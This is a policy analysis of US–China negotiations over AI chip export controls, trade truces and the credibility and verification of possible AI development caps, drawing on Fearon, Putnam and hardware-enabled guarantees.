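| H20 licences, from August 2025 | Rare-earth magnets | Disputed: Lutnick asserted it, and China's commerce ministry said Washington acted on its own initiative |
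| H20 licences, from August 2025 | 15 percent of sales, from the companies | Trump confirmed it for Nvidia, but no regulation followed |
| Suspension of the affiliates rule, November 2025, later extended | Suspension of China's October 9 export controls | Documented: both governments published it |
| H200 licences under the January 2026 rule | A 25 percent import duty | Documented: Trump announced the sales and the 25 percent together |
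| H200 licences under the January 2026 rule | Goodwill before the 2026 summits | Inferred from the timing |
| No additions to the Entity List for more than a year | Calm in the trade truce | Inferred from unnamed sources and the lack of new listings |

Farm purchases are harder to link to export controls. The White House listed soybean purchases among the results of the Busan meeting, but neither government tied them to a particular control. China promised more farm purchases in May 2026, and in September it pledged to buy American coal, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Neither government announced a new chip concession at those meetings.

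China made no public commitment on AI in exchange for chips, perhaps because Washington did not ask for one. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* described an administration focused on the immediate problems of TikTok, critical minerals and soybeans. The two governments may have an unwritten understanding, but nothing published points to one.

The United States also made no visible concession on chips to get the AI commitments. The two governments revived their AI dialogue in May at a summit where chip controls were notably absent, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). They reached the Shenzhen understanding three days after Washington tightened its controls. So far, China has been willing to talk about AI without getting chips in exchange, perhaps because the commitments require so little of it. A cap on development would require much more,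 and Beijing could reasonably expect something substantial in return.

### Whether selling chips creates leverage or uses it up

Supporters of selling AI chips to China think the sales would give Washington a supply it could cut off if China agreed to a limit on AI and then broke it. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration wanted the Chinese to keep using American technology "because they still rely upon it", as quoted in Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* pointed out that this reasoning leads to a "sliding scale", in which Washington releases better chips as Huawei's improve.

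The threat to cut off chip sales is weaker than it sounds, because chips already sold would keep working. If Chinese companies bought 200,000 chips a year for three years before a cutoff, they would still have 600,000. They would fall behind only gradually, as American companies bought newer ones. Beijing could also retaliate by withholding rare earths, and it has been preparing for a cutoff for years. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the idea of China staying "hooked" on American AI technology contradicted everything known about Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

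Opponents of the sales think each one reduces the advantage that would make China want a deal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) called advanced hardware the one undeniable American advantage and put the US share of the world's AI supercomputing resources at nearly 75 percent. McGuire estimated that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. If so, and leaving aside smuggled and rented chips, exports equal to 2 percent of American production would double China's new supply and halve the American lead in new computing power.

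McGuire would keep chips out of the talks and tighten the controls. He thought this could extend the American lead in AI from about eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, Beijing would then be frightened enough by American AI to accept limits on its own development in return for modest limits on America's. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating.

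But under this plan, the United States would have less reason to accept limits of its own once it was two years ahead. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had far more warheads, but they did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. By analogy, a large American lead might still allow an AI incident channel but make a cap on development harder to reach.

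Chinese strategists may draw a different lesson from that history. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now heads the AI Policy Network, mentioned US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall told the story in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). McGuire also cites Chinese military strategists who believe that arms control concessions weakened Moscow. If Xi shares this view, pressure might make him more suspicious of any limit Washington proposes.

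### What the offer is worth to Beijing

Chinese officials complain about the chip controls at nearly every opportunity, yet Beijing restricted imports of the H200 when Washington licensed it. One explanation, offered by researchers at Fudan University in May, is that Beijing would see paying the American government a share and letting an American laboratory test the chips as recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. The testing also raised fears of tampering and back doors. The researchers doubted that China would accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

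This complicates any exchange of chips for AI limits. Washington needs conditions to stop the chips from reaching the Chinese military, but each condition makes the offer less attractive to Beijing. China also has its own AI chips, though they are inferior. The Fudan researchers put domestic chips at more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in the Chinese market in 2025.

Washington has also given away some of what it could have offered. It licensed the H200 without publicly asking China for anything in return, so it could now use that chip mainly as a threat, by revoking the licences. Beijing would lose little, because it has admitted so few of the chips. Two days after Trump's announcement, FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) noted reports that China would limit purchases and exclude some of the approved chips from its subsidy programmes.

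The H200 still has some value to China. Chinese companies asked for far more H200s than either government allowed, and deliveries in summer 2026 suggest that the development boosters won at least a small concession. But Beijing probably wants other things more. Under Wu's grand bargain, Washington would loosen export controls and take civilian companies such as Huawei off the Entity List. Beall heard complaints in Beijing about export controls, limits on remote access and entity listings, always in that order.

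Those concessions would hurt the United States more than H200 sales do. If Huawei could buy foreign chipmaking equipment freely, it could make better chips, and Washington would lose both the Chinese dependence on American chips that supporters of sales hope for and the chip shortage in China that opponents want to preserve.

### Proposals to exchange chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 but told The Wire China that he changed his mind after visiting China in 2026. He proposes that both governments review AI models before release and control how companies release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Neither country would let its companies publish the weights of powerful models. In return, Washington could offer to loosen or remove its chip controls as a "sweetener", though Mallaby would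 not give them up unilaterally.

Mallaby expected other countries to follow because none of them has its own technology stack. He did not say how many chips China would get, or when. Part of his deal would be easy to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights. Checking whether Chinese officials had reviewed a model seriously would be much harder, and the deal would not stop either country from developing a dangerous model in secret.

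His evidence of Chinese interest is limited, as he admits. In about 30 conversations about AI over eight days, he found that people raised safety without prompting. But the translator of his book warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School objected to his comparison with nuclear treaties because it is much harder to define unacceptable uses of AI than to recognise a weapon. McGuire objected that the chip shortage would hurt China more as AI systems grew, so this was the wrong time to relieve it.

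Most of the experts who want talks accept that summits can help with AI, but they don't think Trump should trade chip access for progress on it. Singer opposes such a trade, and Beall wants export controls to tighten while the two governments cooperate on a narrow set of shared dangers. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that chip access should not be "bartered for promises on risks that know no borders".

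China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that Washington could instead offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. Access has an advantage over hardware as a bargaining tool because the provider can switch it off at once. Offering access would also help address Chinese fears that American companies will keep such models to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed.

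### Checking compliance through the chips

A cap on AI development would need stronger checks than Mallaby's proposal offers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how they are used. The agreement would also prohibit research aimed at superintelligence, but people could keep using current AI.

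The chips themselves might help verify compliance with AI limits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could confirm specific facts about the chip's work without revealing the rest. For example, a Chinese laboratory could show that it had stayed under a training limit while keeping its model secret. The processor could also enforce rules, such as restricting where the chip works or requiring a renewable operating licence. Washington could then disable chips already sold to China by refusing to renew their licences.

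Beijing would have good reason to refuse such a chip if Americans had designed it alone. It summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, and a remotely controlled licence is close to what it feared. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival countries could design the processor together and publish the design. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results.

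Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them. With 3,000, the chance rises to 95 percent. This makes it risky to build a large secret training cluster from altered chips. Sampling offers little protection against theft of a finished model, which might take only one altered device, because that device would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being tested.

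In principle, a deal could use these chips to give China more computing power and to check whether it was keeping its promises. But the two countries would also have to register or restrict the ordinary AI chips they already have, along with new ones from Huawei. *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes giving American chipmakers wider access to foreign markets if they build in safety features, but excludes China because of the risk that it would get around those features. Hardware checks are therefore unlikely to be ready for a first agreement.

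### What a first agreement could contain

A modest agreement would not need to involve chips. While Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing in May, Beall asked for a sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk, and for an empowered official on each side. The governments have since gone somewhat further by announcing a dialogue and an incident channel, but they have not said publicly who will staff the channel.

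Singer would start with methods of testing models for extreme risks. The two sides could discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. AI companies would advise on what was safe to share. He would exclude the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from models, and specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous.

The governments could also ask their leading developers to publish safety test results with each major release. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research organisation Concordia that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had done so for any release in the past year. Outsiders could then count how many companies complied, though publication would not prove that the tests were good.

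On military AI, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes building on the 2024 nuclear statement. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. They could also divide nuclear operations into steps and agree on which steps should not use AI. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so negotiators would have to decide, for instance, whether AI may help analyse a missile warning as well as whether it may order a launch.

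## The case that such deals are too unstable to carry AI limits

A government that accepts a limit on AI gives something up at once but benefits only if the other side keeps its own promise for years. It therefore needs a credible commitment, which is a promise it has reason to believe the other side will keep when doing so requires sacrifices. US chip policy since April 2025 has given Beijing reasons to doubt US promises. Ganglani (2026) wrote in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the rule on rented chips, which Washington released three days before the leaders met in November, showed how easily relations could tip back into a trade war.

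### Tying hands and sinking costs

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise to the other. The economist Thomas Schelling thought governments could solve this problem by making it impossible or very damaging for themselves to break their word. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a promise or threat believable. One is to tie their hands by creating "audience costs", meaning that people at home will punish them if they back down. The other is to sink costs by paying in advance for something, such as mobilising troops, that a government would be unlikely to pay for unless it was serious.

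In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave this way.

American audience costs mostly weaken a chip deal, because Trump is more likely to lose political support by allowing chip sales to China than by ending them. He announced the H200 sales publicly, but few voters would punish him for cutting China off again, and a House committee voted 42 to 2 to restrict such sales. Farmers are an exception, because they would lose sales if the truce collapsed. Trump said at Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", and George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump after Republican losses in agricultural states.

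A cap on AI development would have no obvious group of supporters like the farmers. If reports spread that China was cheating, many Americans might blame the president for still holding back American laboratories.

Washington has not incurred large sunk costs either. The duty on the H200 was designed to raise money, and the affiliates rule was only six weeks old when Trump suspended it. Delivered chips come closer to a sunk cost because Washington cannot recall them, but few have reached mainland China. Under an AI limit, each government could incur sunk costs by registering its chips, admitting inspectors or shutting down some computing capacity before the other reciprocated.

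Martin's *International Institutions* (2010) applies Fearon's distinction to international bodies, which can influence governments by committing them or by serving as costly signals. The AI dialogue has done little of either so far. Sending officials to a meeting is easy, and a government could stop sending them without losing much.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) doubts that governments tie their hands much, arguing that they prefer flexible commitments because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war. His evidence is about promises to fight, but a president who suspected China of secretly breaking an AI cap would also want a way out of the deal.

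An agreement can last even if it allows the parties to leave. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The current trade truce runs for only two months at a time, and neither government has announced a notice period for leaving early.

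### A deal also has to pass at home

Leaders may also be unable to keep promises they made in good faith. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments while also needing the support of agencies, legislators and interest groups at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough domestic support a "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

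He used the term "voluntary defection" for breaking a promise out of self-interest, and "involuntary defection" for failing to get a promise approved or carried out at home. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a leader who has changed his mind can blame his legislature. Audience costs help deter voluntary defection, but they do not give a leader votes he lacks or make a reluctant agency act.

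Approval in Putnam's sense does not require a vote or a democracy. The H200 sales needed Trump's permission, licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a willing seller, orders from Chinese companies and import permits from Beijing. Sales slowed when Beijing withheld permits and stopped when Nvidia ended its shipments.

Putnam's main example shows that leaders' deals can work. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national output, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did. He could then have broken his promise, but he kept it, and the governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

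Putnam thought this was possible because a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. The summit gave each minority the leverage to win at home. Carter also said the leaders had been "careful not to promise more than" they could deliver. The negotiators seem to have trusted one another to keep promises that were clear and within each leader's power.

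Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in three different ways, so its content is unclear. Trump could largely carry it out himself because he commands the armed forces, but a cap on AI development would probably need a new law to bind American laboratories, and he cannot pass one alone.

Beijing seems to be following American domestic politics closely. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blamed divisions within the administration for the latest chip restrictions, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She called Trump "Xi's best option" and thought Xi's team should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration before the Miami summit. But Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments helped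 draft the restrictions, sat beside Trump at Shenzhen. If Chinese officials conclude that Trump could not stop the restrictions, they may blame him less for them but also expect less from his next promise.

### How long the decisions lasted

The table covers the main American decisions on chips and related trade measures, as of December 5, 2026.

| US decision | Start | End or change | Duration | What ended or changed it |
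|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating rented computing power as outside export controls | January 2009 | November 19, 2026 | Almost 18 years | A rule that BIS issued at the direction of the Treasury and National Security Council |
| Presumption of denial for chips as fast as the H200 | October 2023 | January 15, 2026 | About 27 months | Trump's decision to allow H200 sales |
| H20 ban | April 9, 2025 | July 14, 2025, when Nvidia announced an assurance of licences | About 3 months; 4 until the first licences | The administration, after trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying |
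| Limits on chip-design software and jet-engine parts | Late May 2025 | June 10, 2025, when negotiators agreed to lift them | About 2 weeks | The London deal on rare earths |
| 15 percent share of H20 sales | August 10, 2025 | January 15, 2026, when a 25 percent duty began for the H200 | About 5 months, with no regulation | Trump's new terms for a better chip |
| Affiliates rule | September 29, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | 6 weeks | Trump's bargain with Xi at Busan |
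| Threat of an extra 100 percent tariff | October 10, 2025 | October 30, 2025 | 20 days; never took effect | Trump's bargain with Xi at Busan |
| Suspension of the affiliates rule | November 10, 2025 | Runs to January 10, 2027 | Almost 13 months so far | Still in force |
| Permission to sell the H200 | December 8, 2025 | November 17, 2026, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping | Just over 11 months; the policy remains | Nvidia, after Beijing limited imports |

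Six of this administration's decisions in the table have since ended or changed, after a median of about ten weeks. That figure overstates the turnover somewhat because it includes a threat that never took effect and leaves out policies that held, such as the refusal to sell Blackwell chips to China.

American concessions to China have lasted much longer than American restrictions. Trump suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks, and the suspension has already lasted about nine times as long. Beijing has therefore seen few outright breaches of the concessions Washington put in writing.

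Chinese officials have had more reason to complain when new restrictions came during periods of calm. Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips days after the Geneva talks in May 2025, issued the affiliates rule that September while both sides were holding off on tariffs, and restricted rented chips in November 2026 during the Busan truce. None of the published truce terms clearly prohibited these steps. Under a similarly narrow AI agreement, either government could comply with the wording while restricting something else the other cared about.

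### Who reversed the decisions, and what might prevent it

Trump dropped the affiliates rule and the tariff threat as part of a bargain, and reversed American policy on the H200. He could do so easily because no statute fixed these policies. A treaty would be hard to ratify because it would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. A future president could still withdraw from it alone, but doing so would probably be more politically damaging than dropping an understanding announced on television. Without a treaty, the two governments could promise several months' notice before withdrawing.

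Commerce officials reportedly resisted action on chip diversion that Trump had approved three times. The Treasury and the National Security Council then got the action they wanted through a new rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its substance, because Trump had reportedly first approved action in May. To prevent similar resistance to an AI limit, the president could settle the dispute between departments before the summit and put one official in charge of carrying out the decision.

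Congress has not yet overturned any of the chip decisions in the table, but it has reversed itself. The Senate passed a defence bill in October 2025 that gave American buyers priority for chips, and negotiators removed that provision 59 days later. A president who wanted an AI limit to last would need to involve leaders of both parties before signing it, especially since Democrats won the midterm elections.

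Nvidia stopped shipping H200s while it still had licences. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A licence allows a company to sell but does not require it to, so Trump could not have guaranteed Xi a supply of chips. Congress could, however, legally require every American laboratory to comply with an AI cap.

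Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200. Reuters described the H200 arrangement as a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated, but neither government has published a Chinese promise to admit the chips. No reform in Washington could have fixed that, because American negotiators would have needed China to commit to something specific in return, such as a number of import permits.

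### Why AI limits need more durability than a tariff truce

Companies learn about a tariff increase quickly because customs officials have to collect it. If China withholds rare-earth licences, factories run short of magnets within weeks. But a laboratory that exceeded a training cap could hide the work among other computing jobs, and the rival government might not find out for months.

A breach of a cap may also be impossible to undo. A government can cut a tariff and refund the money, but a model trained in violation of the cap would still exist after the breach was discovered, and its developers could have copied the weights. The violator could benefit quickly, since training takes weeks or months and the finished model could immediately help with hacking, weapons research or further AI development.

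A simple model shows how these problems combine. Suppose keeping a deal is worth G a month to a government, compared with open rivalry. Secret cheating is worth a larger amount, T, until the other side discovers it after k months and rivalry resumes. Other events, such as a scandal, an election or a quarrel over tariffs, could also end the deal, and it has a probability s of surviving them each month. The government then does better by keeping its promise if:

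G > T × (1 − s^k)

The bracketed expression is the chance that the deal would have collapsed for other reasons before anyone discovered the cheating. A cheater risks less by breaking a deal that is less likely to last. The table shows the longest detection delay, in whole months, at which keeping the promise is still better than cheating. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

| Chance that the deal survives each month | If cheating is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the deal | If cheating is worth 4 times as much |
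|---|---|---|
| 95 percent (average life of 20 months) | 21 months | 5 months |
| 80 percent (average life of 5 months) | 4 months | 1 month |

A tariff truce can survive in the bottom row because each side discovers a breach almost at once. An AI cap might belong in the right-hand column, where even a fairly stable deal needs inspectors who can find cheating within five months. The model's assumption that discovery ends the cheater's advantage also favors the cap. If a secret AI model gave one country a lasting lead, the threat of returning to rivalry would deter cheating much less.

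Instability matters less for modest AI commitments. The AI incident channel would be useful even if it worked for only a year, and if one country stopped answering, neither would gain a dangerous advantage. A promise to keep humans in military decisions needs more stability than the channel but less than a cap. Either military could quietly break the promise by changing its software, but could usually reverse the change.

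### Dependence on two leaders

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." The assurance was friendly, but it covers only the time both men are in power. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. Xi has no term limit as president, but he is in his seventies and has no designated successor.

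American presidents often abandon their predecessors' policies. The Trump administration announced the end of Biden's AI diffusion rule about four months after Biden issued it. Trump also withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, although international inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Barack Obama had not submitted that deal to the Senate as a treaty, but Senate approval might not have prevented the withdrawal. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without seeking the Senate's consent, although the Senate had approved the treaty.

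A president's fixed departure date can weaken a deal well before he leaves office. If Beijing expected the next president to drop a cap in 2029, it would have less to lose by cheating in 2028. American officials would worry that Beijing might drop the cap too, and each side might start preparing for the deal to end while still formally complying.

Both governments are trying to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders personally. They agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said progress depended on concrete action to carry out the two leaders' agreements. A detailed plan with named offices could help officials continue the work under a new president, though that president could still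 cancel it.

### The truce has survived its quarrels

The main reply to this pessimism is that the truce has held for more than a year. Bessent announced its extension on September 23, 2026, even though he said that China, while meeting its soybean pledge, was falling short on other American farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China's commerce ministry welcomed the extension, saying it created a stable environment for cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

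On November 9, the day Washington's extension of the affiliates suspension took effect, China extended several of its own concessions by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that these included a pause in its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported that China also extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on 11 others.

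A harder test came a week later, when China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the American rule on rented chips and threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was about to expire, so the ministry could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Instead, it extended the suspension on November 24, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

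The extension is good evidence that the truce can survive a serious dispute over chips. But China extended the suspension for only two months, after an initial one-year period, which lets it change course easily. Beijing could also apply pressure without formally ending a suspension. Exporters still need licences to supply dual-use goods to the 16 American organisations, and Beijing could slow the approvals.

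Scott Kennedy of CSIS expected the main question in Shenzhen to be what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and thought negotiators might work up to the deadline. Ryan Hass of Brookings said China wanted to "prolong this fragile stability" as long as it could, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). His description fits the evidence, since both governments keep renewing a truce that neither has made permanent.

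Bessent's tolerance of missed farm purchases also points to a problem for AI limits. Both sides can accept 80 percent compliance with a trade pledge and argue about the rest later, but if a laboratory exceeded a cap on training runs just once in ten runs, that run could matter more than the nine that complied.

### Mutual dependence as enforcement

The truce has lasted without a treaty partly because each government keeps its promises for fear of retaliation. Beijing can withhold rare earths that American factories need if Washington tightens its controls too far, and Washington can respond by cutting off chips, design software and aircraft parts.

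Reiter notes that Greek states in the Peloponnesian War sometimes exchanged hostages because oaths were not enough to secure peace. Rare earths and American technology now play a similar role. Putnam cites research by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane suggesting that governments are much less tempted to cheat when they expect to meet again. Trump and Xi expect to meet four times in 2026, which gives each frequent chances to reward or punish the other.

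This kind of enforcement does not require trust or a law, so it could support an AI agreement too. Washington could threaten to cut off access to American technology if Beijing broke a cap, and Beijing could respond to a American violation by withholding rare earths. Licensed chips add little to Washington's threat, because so few have reached the mainland.

Each country's dependence on the other also weakens as it looks for other suppliers. China is buying more domestic chips, and the United States has strong reason to develop other sources of magnets. An AI cap might have to last longer than either country needs to replace the other's supplies.

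The greater difficulty is deciding when to carry out the threat. Both sides can see a tariff, so they usually agree about what happened even if they disagree about who is to blame. But American intelligence might suspect a secret AI training run without being able to prove it. Cutting off technology on suspicion could destroy the trade truce over a mistake, while waiting for proof could give the cheater the time it needs. The two governments can use their mutual dependence to punish a breach of an AI limit only if both can reliably detect one.

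### How a law would change the bargaining

Congress could make some American promises more believable. Putnam quotes Schelling's observation that a president bargaining under legislative authority has "a firm position that is visible to its negotiating partners". During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that any treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators, which gave him a reason to refuse further concessions.

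Suppose that China would accept an AI cap in return for at least 200,000 advanced chips a year, and that Trump could sell up to 500,000 without losing too much support at home. Any number between the two would allow a deal, and Chinese negotiators would press for the higher end. If Congress limited sales to 250,000, Trump could still make a deal, and on better terms. A limit of 100,000 would prevent a deal even if both leaders wanted one.

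The proposed 18-month ban on Blackwell sales illustrates this trade-off. If Beijing has been holding out for a better chip, a statutory ban would be more convincing than Trump's current refusal, which he could reverse in a day. But while in force, the ban would also prevent him from offering Blackwell in any bargain over AI limits. If it began at the end of December 2026, it would expire around the end of June 2028, leaving Trump less than seven months in office to offer the chip.

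The proposed congressional review of licences would strengthen an American promise to withhold chips but weaken a promise to supply them. Xi would have to consider that Congress might block a shipment Trump had offered in good faith, which would be a clear case of what Putnam called involuntary defection.

Congress could also pass a law to support an exchange. The law could authorise a fixed number of chips each year as long as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to a cap, and require American laboratories to observe the same cap. China would then depend less on one president's word. If the law gave the president no discretion to suspend the arrangement, Trump's successor could not end it without new legislation. None of the three bills that leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill would do this.
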